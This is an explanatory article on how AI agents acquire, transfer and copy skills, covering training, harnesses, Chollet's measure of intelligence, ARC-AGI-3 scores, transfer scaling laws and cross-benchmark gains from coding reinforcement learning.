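# How AI Agents Learn, Transfer and Copy Skills

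## Skills, learning and the ways a skill can be passed on

A general-purpose learning agent is a single AI system that can learn many kinds of task, whereas most software does only the job its programmers wrote it for. Anyone who runs such an agent will eventually need to know what it would take for the agent to do a second job, and for another agent to do the first. People have to study in both cases. An accountant who moves abroad has to learn the new tax code, and a colleague who wants the accountant's skill has to learn it too. Software allows other methods. An operator can copy the whole system onto another machine, train a different system to imitate it, or write the method down and pass on the document. These methods differ greatly in cost and in how much of the skill they transfer.

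Most agents of this kind now run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that reads and produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a harness, the code around the model that controls when it is called and what happens to its answers. A skill can depend on either part.

### What training changes

A neural network is a long calculation. Text enters as numbers, which pass through layers of simple connected units, and each connection multiplies the value passing along it by a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary programming, in which people write the instructions by hand. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, equates a trained model with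 one particular configuration of billions of weights. Whatever the network has learned about depreciation or filing deadlines is somewhere in those numbers, but the file that holds them has no labels to show where.

A network starts with random weights and can do nothing useful. In pretraining, the developer runs it over an enormous body of text and has it predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the true token more probable. If θ denotes all the weights, training reduces the sum of −log p(token | earlier tokens; θ) over the text, which falls as the network gives more probability to the tokens that actually appear. Predicting the next line of a tax manual well requires some understanding of tax, so this training can produce broad knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that pretraining,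 which produces a base model, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

A base model continues text, so a developer who wants it to prepare tax returns has to train it further. Fine-tuning does this with a narrower set of examples, perhaps several thousand sets of company accounts, each paired with the return that a qualified person prepared from it. Reinforcement learning (RL) can work without example returns. The system acts, the result is scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score may come from human raters or, where the task allows, from an automatic check, such as whether the totals on a return match the ledger.

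Both methods normally change the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing fine-tuning as a removable filter over a neutral core. When an agent has to learn a second job, the new training changes weights that the first job depends on.

### What the agent reads, and what surrounds it

After training, the weights normally stay fixed. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that keep their experience in an outside store, explains that most operators run their LLM agents frozen because continual updating is costly and complicated. The context still varies. This is the text the model is given when it produces an answer, and it may include the user's request, the client's accounts, pages from a manual and the conversation so far. In use, the model is a function from a prompt p to an answer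 a, which van Duijn and colleagues write as f(p) → a. Information from one call reaches the next only if something outside the model puts it into the next prompt.

A model can pick up a task from its context without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model shown three invoices with their correct expense categories will often sort a fourth. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points out that because the weights don't change, in-context learning can't erase older skills, but it can use only as much material as fits in the context.

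The harness, the software around the model, gives the model the current state of the job, checks its output for tool requests, runs the requested tool, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats until the job is complete. A tax agent's tools might include a spreadsheet, a search over legislation and a connection to the authority's filing system. The harness can also keep files between sessions, so an LLM product can hold information in three places, which Lin distinguishes: the weights, the context, and external stores such as logs, user profiles and document collections.

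*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reviews evidence that changing the harness, the outer layer around a model, changes what the same model can do. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) adds that developers now train frontier models with particular harnesses in the loop, so the two develop together. A claim that "the model" can do a job is therefore usually about a model inside some harness, and it may not hold in another.

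### What counts as a skill

A skill is the ability to do a class of tasks to a stated standard, including tasks that the system did not meet in training. Suppose a firm's agent has learned to prepare company tax returns in country A. The class might be annual returns for companies below a certain size. The standard might be that a qualified reviewer finds no material error in 98 out of 100 returns, all from companies whose accounts the agent has never seen. Changing any of these conditions changes the claim about what the agent can do. An agent can meet the standard for small retailers and fall well short of it for banks.

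Research papers often use "skill" to mean something other than the ability itself. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, found the word used for six different things, including program code, written lessons, packages of instructions, small sets of added weights and records of past attempts. An agent may get an ability from most of these, but having them does not guarantee that it will. A package of written instructions, often with scripts, is better called a "skill file", so that "skill" can refer to the ability.

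Knowing a fact is not the same as having a skill. An agent may have the tax filing deadline in its weights, or look it up, and still be unable to turn a disorderly ledger into a tax return. Even knowing a complete method may not be enough. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap", in which an LLM writes out a correct algorithm and then makes errors when it tries to carry out the steps itself. Testing whether an agent can state a method is therefore different from testing whether it can carry it out. They note that commercial chatbots sometimes get around the problem by passing the algorithm to an ordinary program interpreter, and that people have the same trouble with long division. The studies they rely on date from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to how wide the gap is in the newest models.

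One good tax return also doesn't prove that the agent has the skill, because the accounts may have resembled a training example or the agent may have guessed right on the one doubtful item. Lin considers it a common error to infer stable competence from a striking demonstration, and asks evaluators to specify the prompts, tools and memory under which a capability appears, test whether it holds up when conditions change, and examine failures in realistic use. For the tax agent, that means testing it on many unseen companies, including some with complications such as a change of accounting date, losses from earlier years, or half the invoices in a foreign currency.

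### Learning and competence

The ability to learn is different from skill, though people confuse the two in everyday speech. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people call a child intelligent for its capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for competence. He imagines an expert who cannot form new long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. This person could still solve hard problems brilliantly, and people would still call them intelligent. Drexler says that separating learning from competence is standard practice in software, and this point forms part of his wider case for many specialised AI services over one all-purpose agent.

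An AI system can perform a task without learning from it. A model with fixed weights has the same abilities on its ten-thousandth tax return as on its first. Likewise, in reinforcement learning (RL), rewards shape the weights during training, but the finished system works without them. Pretraining is nearly the opposite, since the network learns from tax manuals without preparing any returns. A person also gathers experience from only one life, whereas a developer can pool the records of thousands of running copies, train once on the combined data and distribute the improved model.

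An agent's skill at a task and its ability to learn new ones should therefore be measured separately. An agent that files flawless tax returns in country A might need an enormous amount of training to handle country B, while one that is mediocre in A might learn B's rules from a few worked examples. Drexler counts the ability to learn as a capability in its own right, and the AI researcher François Chollet goes further, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

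Drexler wrote before today's LLMs, and in-context learning somewhat blurs his distinction. An agent with frozen weights can apply a reviewer's correction hours later if the harness stores the correction and puts it back into the context. The system as a whole has then learned something, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The distinction is still clear for a model alone, but applying it to a system with memory takes more care.

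### Five routes for one skill

Drexler writes that people pass on knowledge through instruction and study, while AI systems do so by download. The tax agent example shows that "download" describes only some transfers between AI systems. When the receiver differs from the giver, the transfer involves something much like instruction.

If a developer trains a tax agent for country A from random weights, the network has to learn to read, calculate and tell an asset from an expense before it can use a tax code. Learning from scratch is the most expensive route because the developer pays for this general ability as well as the tax training, but it puts no earlier skill at risk because the network has none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. A tax agent need not be a leading system, and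 in practice a developer would avoid most of the expense by fine-tuning an existing base model.

Now the firm expands into country B and trains its existing agent on B's rules. The agent can already read a balance sheet, reconcile accounts and follow a cross-reference in a statute. The more the two countries have in common, the less training the agent needs, but the training may weaken its skill in A because it changes the same weights. Similarities between the countries can also cause mistakes in B. If A lets companies deduct a certain kind of entertainment and B does not, an agent that keeps its old habit will prepare a wrong return in B. Transfer is the effect of one skill on learning or doing another, and it is called negative transfer when the effect is harmful. A prudent firm saves a copy of the original weights before it starts, so that if the training goes badly it can still run a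 separate agent for each country, though it then has to maintain both.

Copying is the method that the word "download" describes best. The firm opens a second office and runs the same weights on a machine there. This requires only transferring a file and having the hardware to run it, because the receiver doesn't have to learn anything. But copying leaves behind whatever the first agent kept outside its weights, which can be a lot, including the connection to the filing system, the notes on each client, and the standing instructions that the harness inserted at the start of every job. Without them, identical weights may well prepare worse tax returns in the new office. Copying also reproduces faults, so if training left the original with a wrong treatment of leases, every duplicate has it too.

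A different model, such as a newer one from another developer, cannot simply use the file. Its network may have more layers or another layout, and even if the layouts match, numbers in the same positions will generally serve different purposes because the models were trained separately. Adapters, the small sets of added weights that give a fixed base model a further skill, have the same limit, and Li classes them as usable only with a compatible base model. The common solution is distillation, in which the old agent, the teacher, produces a large number of worked returns and the new model, the student, trains on them. This requires a new round of training, and someone must already have paid to train the teacher. It also loses any part of the skill that the teacher's outputs don't show. If none of the returns involved a merger, for example, the student gets no training on mergers from this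 teacher.

Finally, the firm can write the method down as a skill file that lists which records to request, what order to work in and which items usually go wrong, perhaps with a script that checks the totals. Written instructions need no training, but they take up room in the context at every use and omit whatever their author could not put into words. In Li's comparison, such files do well because people can inspect them, revise them without retraining and use them with models from different developers. However, the agent must already be able to do most of what they mention. "Reconcile the directors' loan account before you compute the interest" is a useful reminder to an agent that knows accounting but very little help to one that does not. The knowing-doing gap also applies, since an agent may restate the instruction perfectly and still get the reconciliation wrong.

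The firm could also give the agent that already knows country A's tax rules a file of written rules for country B. If further training and written rules produced equally good tax returns, the choice would depend on how many returns the firm prepares. If training on B costs T once, and the written rules cost W to write plus r in extra computing for each return, training becomes cheaper once the firm prepares more than (T − W)/r returns. Equal quality is a large assumption, though, and tax law changes. A new budget may mean another round of training for the agent trained on B, but a few edited paragraphs for the agent that uses written rules.

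## Learning a new skill quickly or from scratch

The training cost T in that comparison depends on the agent as well as on country B's tax code. An agent that already prepares returns for a similar country might need a few dozen examples, while a network with random weights would need an enormous number. Learning efficiency is the skill a system gains relative to the experience it uses. For a fixed standard, such as no material error in 98 out of 100 unseen returns, the more efficient learner reaches it with less practice.

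Practice can be measured in examples, actions, hours or computing, and a system may use little of one and a lot of another. For example, an agent that spends an hour of computing on every practice return may need few returns but still use a lot of computing. The system's starting point matters even more than which measure is used.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose agents X and Y both reach the standard for country B, X after 100 practice tax returns and Y after 10,000. By that count, X is a hundred times as efficient. But suppose X's developer had already trained it on 50,000 returns from other countries, while Y started from a general base model. If we count all their tax practice, Y is more efficient, because it used 10,000 returns and X used 50,100.

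Which count matters depends on who is asking. A firm that already owns X cares only about the next 100 returns. A firm that has to pay for everything should ask how many countries it wants to cover. If each new country costs X 100 returns and Y 10,000, then k countries cost 50,000 + 100k against 10,000k, and X is cheaper from the sixth country onwards. (This assumes that Y gets no help from the countries it has already learned, which is unlikely. Measuring that help is a subject of its own.)

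Neither count shows which agent is the better learner. To find out, a researcher would have to give both the same start, for instance by training Y on the same 50,000 returns, and then compare how many returns from country B each one needs.

### Chollet's definition

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks.

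Chollet thinks it makes no sense to call a system intelligent without specifying a scope, which is the range of tasks under consideration. He considers even human intelligence specialised. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest point.

Priors are whatever the system already has that bears on the task before it starts to practise. To measure them, Chollet uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Let S be the shortest program that does the task to the required standard, and H(S) its length. Let H(S | start) be the length of the shortest program that produces S with the help of the system in its initial state. Then

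priors = [H(S) − H(S | start)] / H(S),

which is the share of the solution that the system has from the beginning. A large store of irrelevant knowledge adds nothing to it. A tax agent's knowledge of French poetry is not a prior for country B.

Chollet defines experience as the relevant new information a system receives during practice, as a share of the same H(S). Practice that repeats what the system has already learned therefore doesn't count. If one system absorbs everything useful in ten steps and another needs a hundred, Chollet counts ten steps of experience for the first and a hundred for the second.

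Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test departs from the practice. Suppose all the practice returns come from companies that keep their books in local currency. The shortest program that gets them right doesn't convert currency, so it fails on a company with dollar accounts. If S is the real solution and S′ is the shortest practice solution, the difficulty is H(S | S′)/H(S), the share of S that S′ leaves out. In Chollet's example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled False and 0.15 labelled True. The rule "True if above zero" fits both but fails on the next point, −0.1, which is True. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, so preparing for new cases can mean keeping information that past cases didn't require.

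In the earlier example, suppose X began with 95% of the information needed for country B and Y began with 40%. X then had to learn the remaining 5% from its 100 returns, or 20 returns per percentage point, while Y had to learn 60% from its 10,000, or about 167 per point. X is still more efficient, but by a factor of about eight instead of a hundred. These percentages are invented, and nobody could calculate the real ones, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet's formulas are useful mainly as a list of what a fair comparison must hold constant.

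Chollet's best-known claim is that developers can "buy" skill. They can write the solution in by hand, as the programmers of chess engines once did, or they can add data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores situations with the right response to each. When it meets a new situation, it uses the response for the closest match. With unlimited examples, such a table could master any video game, but it would be no better at learning a second game than it was at learning the first.

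This doesn't matter to many buyers. A firm that will only ever need returns for country A can reasonably pay for 100,000 examples and ignore how the agent learns. Chollet accepts that skill at a task is the right measure when people want only that exact task done. But the score can mislead people who use it to predict how the agent will handle a different job. In 2019 he judged that the neural networks of the time were close to the lookup table, though he left open that later methods might generalise more strongly.

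### Agents trained for each task, and agents that generalise

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo drew a related distinction between agents that do well at many tasks because their developers optimised them for each one, and agents that can do new tasks with little or no task-specific training because they generalise from earlier experience. He compared the first approach to electricity, a general technology that engineers have to adapt to each use. His example of the second was humans, who can do modern jobs that evolution did not prepare them for. He expected task-by-task training to work well where data are plentiful, but to have more trouble with jobs like running a large company, which offer few chances to practise.

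Current language models can generalise, but developers also do a great deal of training for particular kinds of work. A model that sorts a client's invoices after three examples is generalising, because nobody trained it on that client. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that, from what he hears, every AI company has teams producing new reinforcement learning environments to add to the training mix. He suspects that these teams often take their ideas from the tests the company wants to do well on. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models can automate a field when the base model knows enough about it and correctness can be checked exactly, but that they still depend on training for particular tasks, now at the level of reasoning.

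So Ngo's distinction makes more sense when applied to a model and a task together than to a model alone. The same model may be an optimised specialist when writing Python and a generalist when filling in an unfamiliar expense form. A high score in a field the model was heavily trained in is therefore poor evidence of how well it learns, and a test of learning needs tasks the developer did not prepare it for.

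### Learning within the context

In-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged, can be very quick. Suppose country B has its own expense codes and the prompt contains ten invoices with the correct code beside each. In the network's layers, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens, so when the network processes "taxi" on the eleventh invoice, it can use the code beside "taxi" on the fourth. It then produces a probability for each possible code. If the chosen code is wrong, the harness adds the reviewer's correction to the next prompt, where the network can use it for the twelfth invoice. In the notation f(p) → a, the function f stays the same while the prompt p grows.

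Networks acquire this ability during pretraining, without anyone having to program it. Ordinary text contains many passages whose beginning sets a rule for the rest, such as glossaries, tables and lists of worked exercises. A network that picks up the rule predicts the later tokens better, so pretraining strengthens whatever in the weights makes this possible.

An agent loses what it learned in context when the context ends, so a new session starts without knowing country B's codes. If the harness saves notes for later prompts, the agent has to process them again each time and gets back only what they contain. If it worked out that a certain supplier's invoices are usually misdated but didn't write that down, it has to find out again. An agent can also lose information during a long job, because the context has a limit. The harness can cut off the oldest material or replace it with a summary,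 which developers call compaction, and either may drop something that later matters.

### Learning to learn

The other approach, called meta-learning, is to train a system on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to the next one. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine, 2017) introduced a well-known version, which aims to find starting weights that need only a little training to do well on a new task.

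For the tax agent, a developer might collect returns from 40 countries. She makes a copy of the current weights θ for each country, trains it briefly on ten of that country's returns and tests it on ten others. With one training step of size α, the copy for country i has weights θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), where Lᵢ is the error on its training returns and ∇ gives the direction in which that error rises fastest. She then adjusts the original θ in the direction that would have reduced the sum of the trained copies' test errors, and repeats the process to make that sum as small as possible. For a 41st country, she trains θ on ten returns in the same way and can keep the resulting weights.

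A second version keeps the weights fixed during each task. The developer uses reinforcement learning on a large collection of games, lets the network remember its earlier moves within a game, and scores it on the game as a whole. Early exploration raises the score if it helps the network finish later levels faster, so training tends to produce networks that try things out, notice what happens and act on it. The network adapts within its context and loses what it learned when the game ends. Pretraining on varied text gives language models a similar ability, even though the only goal is to predict text.

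Meta-learning moves the effort of learning to an earlier stage. Practice on 40 countries becomes a prior for the 41st, just as X's 50,000 returns did. That prior helps only to the extent that the new task resembles the old ones. If the first 40 countries tax profits and country 41 taxes land, the starting weights may be no better than an ordinary base model's, and possibly worse.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. To keep the comparison between AI and people fair, the puzzles use only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple counting and basic geometry. Every puzzle is different, so memorising old ones shouldn't help.

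Developers still found a way to prepare. The foundation explains that a model can generate puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, over millions of examples. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the standard code for the puzzle colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was scoring 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

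ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and acts by pressing one of a few keys or clicking. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Most of the games are private, and the foundation deliberately made these harder than the public games and gave them different mechanics.

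If people complete a level in *h* actions and an AI system takes *a* actions, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with *h*/*a* capped at 1.15. A system that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths, so a system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so the score reflects how much experience of the game a system needs, in something close to Chollet's sense, but not how much computing it uses.

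ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it on their first attempt. For many games, six or more did. The figure h is the median result among those who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. An average member of the public would probably score well below 100% under the same rules. Even so, humans were far ahead of the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%.

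### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In July 2026 Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model had set records on the same set of private games, with 62.7% using the Standard harness and 99.9% using the Provider Adapter harness.

The difference is what the model keeps between moves. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets Astra carry forward notes it chooses to write, but discards the hidden reasoning behind each move. Astra filled its notes with objects, coordinates, rules and planned moves in its own shorthand. The Provider Adapter preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it grows long.

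OpenAI had complained about this in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model reached 38.3% in OpenAI's own run with retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol completed all six levels of one game with these settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

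Astra's weights are the same in both harnesses, so the gap of 37 points can't come from anything it learned in training. It comes from whether Astra still has, at its next move, what it worked out while playing. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), possibly because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. A good part of what an agent learns within its context may never reach its notes.

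Earlier harnesses contained help with the games, but the gap is not evidence that the Provider Adapter did. A harness from Duke University, designed with a few of the public games in mind, raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. In Chollet's terms, the designers had raised the model's skill by adding priors. The Decoder reports that Chollet, responding to OpenAI's July results, ruled out harnesses of that kind but accepted general settings that are open to every user of a company's API and were not developed for the test. The gap is also a poor measure of progress from one model to the next. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as TNW admits its own did, but those figures come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

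The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with it. The higher score is probably a better indication of how well Astra will learn an unfamiliar job in practice, since a customer would normally use the provider's features.

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games, and it now says it was wrong about the leading models. Astra is still less cost-efficient than people. The run of 55 games that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players less than $18 for each game they completed.

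A more serious doubt is whether the games were new to the model. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The Decoder compared the model's result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less. On a Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but on one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. The same doubt applies to Astra, which also came out months after the format did. If its developers did train on similar games, some of its 99.9% score reflects that training rather than an ability to learn new games from scratch.

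*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that a test built on one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize concedes part of this and doesn't claim that Astra's result amounts to general intelligence. Its games are short, always respond in the same way and have a definite end, whereas a tax agent in country B faces a statute that two experts read differently and a client who remembers a missing invoice in March. The games show that a model with fixed weights can now learn some unfamiliar rules from less experience than people need, but it is still unclear how far this extends to work that takes months.

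### Do people start from scratch?

In a conversation with Patel in late 2025, Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agree that the second will have the better career. Sutskever says that AI models are like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more. He is not surprised that such a model can win competitions but still reintroduce an old bug when a user asks it to fix a new one.

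The students resemble X and Y, and the same question applies to them. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours. Sutskever answered that some people just have "it", which doesn't explain the difference. If the second student grew up taking radios apart and arguing about logic at dinner, the 100 hours were only the last part of a much longer training.

It isn't obvious that people learn new skills quickly from little experience. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but only after some 80,000 waking hours of seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. Evolution also shaped eyes and brains over hundreds of millions of years. If we count pretraining as part of the experience a language model needs to learn a skill, perhaps we should also count childhood and evolution for people.

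Sutskever accepts some of this. He thinks evolution has given people a great deal for sight, hearing and movement, and says that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. He finds childhood less convincing as an equivalent of pretraining, because a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. His main argument is that people reliably learn skills such as algebra and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for. He concludes that people have a better general way of learning, not just more built-in knowledge.

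The argument is good but not decisive, since a recent skill can draw on old abilities. Chollet lists small numbers, distance and the idea of a goal among the things people probably understand from birth, and all three are useful in mathematics. He also distinguishes innate knowledge of the world, which is a prior that a fair test must allow for, from innate assumptions about how to learn, such as that events have causes or that complicated things consist of simpler parts. He considers these assumptions to be intelligence itself, so a test should not correct for them. On this view, evolution could have supplied all of Sutskever's "better way of learning" and it would still count as human intelligence. Chollet admits that the line between the two kinds is partly a matter of choice.

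Childhood is easier to classify. It is experience, so a comparison should count whatever part of it is relevant to the task. The teenager's ten hours are therefore misleading, just as X's 100 returns were. But the model's total is still far larger, and Sutskever's claim that models generalise much worse than people was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2025. Astra's results weaken that claim for short games with fixed rules but don't refute it, because Astra achieved them only after more training than a person could get through in a lifetime.

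Sutskever also doubts that the right goal is a system that already knows every job. By that standard, he says, a human being doesn't qualify as a general intelligence either, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old, a brilliant and eager student who knows rather little. Its developers would send one copy to become a programmer and another to become a doctor, and each would learn by trial and error at work. (He has a further argument about why such learners would specialise, which depends on what training costs.)

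A learner of this kind would have to keep what it learned. Astra can master a game in fewer moves than most people, but playing doesn't change its weights, so without saved notes it would have to work out the same rules again the next day. A junior doctor who forgot every patient overnight would not become a senior one, however quickly she learned. For an agent to grow into a job over months, its harness must save the right information in a form the agent can use, or its developer must train the new skill into the weights, where its existing skills are stored.

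## How one learned skill helps or hinders another

Training the firm's agent on country B's tax code can also affect its other skills, which is called transfer. The agent may get better at payroll, which also involves reading tables of rates and thresholds, or worse at returns for country A. Transfer is positive if the training improves the other skill or makes it easier to learn, negative if it does the opposite, and zero if it makes no difference. If the agent could already do the task that suffers, researchers also call the loss forgetting.

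Transfer largely determines how much more training an agent needs as it covers more countries. The tenth country might need a small fraction of the training that the first one did if transfer is strongly positive. If transfer is mostly negative, the agent also has to be retrained on the earlier countries each time it learns a new one.

### Measuring transfer

Suppose the firm trains two agents for country B on the same practice returns, one starting from a general base model and the other from its country A agent. Before any practice, a reviewer accepts 5% of the base model's returns and 40% of the A agent's. The base model reaches 90% after 8,000 practice returns and the A agent after 2,000. With unlimited practice, however, the base model levels off at 97% and the A agent at 95%, because the A agent never fully loses one of the habits it learned in country A.

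Researchers usually compare starting performance, the training needed to reach a threshold, and final performance. Here the A agent starts 35 points ahead and needs 6,000 fewer returns to reach 90%, but ends 2 points lower. Whether its earlier training helped depends on the standard the firm needs. The firm should start from the A agent if it needs 90%, but not if it needs 96%, which the A agent will never reach.

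Recent experiments on language models mostly measure starting performance. Researchers train a model on one kind of task and test it on another without training it on the second. This test is easy to run and interpret, but it doesn't show whether learning the first task would reduce or increase the training needed for the second. A model trained on the first task could start out no better at the second than a model without that training, and still learn it in half the time.

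### What pretraining is worth in examples

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the saving in training as an amount of data. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on D_F examples, and a network of the same size would need D_E examples to do equally well from random weights. The effective data transferred is

D_T = D_E − D_F.

If fine-tuning on 1,000 examples gives the same result as training from scratch on 20,000, the effective data transferred is 19,000 examples. The developer has to collect 95% fewer examples than she would without the earlier training. As with agent X's 50,000 earlier returns, this count leaves out what the earlier training required.

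The team trained networks of different sizes to predict Python code, some from random weights and some after pretraining on ordinary text. When Python data were scarce, the results roughly followed a power law:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here N is the number of weights, and data is measured in characters. For networks pretrained on text and fine-tuned on Python, k was about 19,000, α about 0.18 and β about 0.38. By this formula, if a network with 100 million weights is fine-tuned on a million characters of Python, pretraining on text helps it as much as about 250 million more characters of Python would. Doubling the fine-tuning data raises the amount transferred by only 13%, while doubling the size of the network raises it by 30%. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, k was about 210,000 and α about 0.096, with the same β. For the same network, pretraining would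 then be equivalent to about 870 million characters of Python, more than three times as much, because the pretraining data was closer to Python.

These constants are now mainly of historical interest. They describe small networks, one target language and errors in predicting text, so a firm can't use them to predict how many tax returns its agent will need. The idea behind them is still useful, although training a large modern model from random weights just to make the comparison would be impractical. The team also found that where Python data was plentiful, small pretrained networks could end up worse than those trained from scratch, which the team called ossification. The A agent that levels off at 95% has the same problem.

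### Why training on one task affects another

Transfer happens because different tasks use the same weights. Let L_A and L_B be the network's errors on tasks A and B, and suppose the developer takes one small training step of size η on task A. The weights θ become θ − η∇L_A. To a first approximation, the error on B then changes by

−η (∇L_A · ∇L_B).

The product in brackets is positive when the same weight changes reduce both errors, so training on A also improves B. It is zero when the changes that reduce A's error don't affect B, and negative when they make B worse. This holds only for a single small step. Over thousands of steps, the relation between the tasks can change, so a task that helps early in training may do harm later.

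Related tasks can make the product positive because of what they share. They share features, such as those the network uses to recognise a date or tell an invoice from a receipt. They may also share procedures, since matching a ledger against a bank statement works in much the same way in any country. They can also share ways of checking work. An agent that has learned to check a total by recomputing it with a different method can do so in both payroll and scheduling, even though knowing the tax code doesn't help with scheduling.

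The same sharing can also cause harm. In country B's documents, "1,250" might mean one and a quarter. Training on them could strengthen the agent's habit of reading a comma as a decimal point, which would lead it to read a country A invoice for 1,250 as 1.25. An agent can avoid this mistake by learning to check which country a document comes from, but it will learn to do this only if the distinction matters in its training data.

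### Gains from coding practice

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) tested how far such sharing goes within one profession. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large coding model from Moonshot AI, with about one pass of reinforcement learning over 1,700 tasks. The model had to change an existing program in 1,000 of these and produce something in a command-line environment in the other 700. Hidden tests checked the results.

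The reward was the share of requested checks that an attempt passed, but it fell to zero if the attempt broke anything that had worked before. An attempt that passed 9 of 12 checks scored 0.75, while one that passed all 12 but broke an old function scored zero. Partial credit matters because this kind of RL learns by comparing several attempts at the same task. If a model has a 5% chance of complete success, all eight of its attempts will fail about 66% of the time, and under an all-or-nothing reward they would all score zero, leaving the algorithm no differences to learn from.

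The trained model scored higher on all six outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which tests adding new features. On three versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, its scores rose from 67.4% to 82.0%, from 1.4% to 12.1%, and from 0% to 7.6%. On SWE-Marathon, which involves building complete systems over several hours, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. Two of the six benchmarks used harnesses that were not part of its training, so the model had not just learned to use one set of tools.

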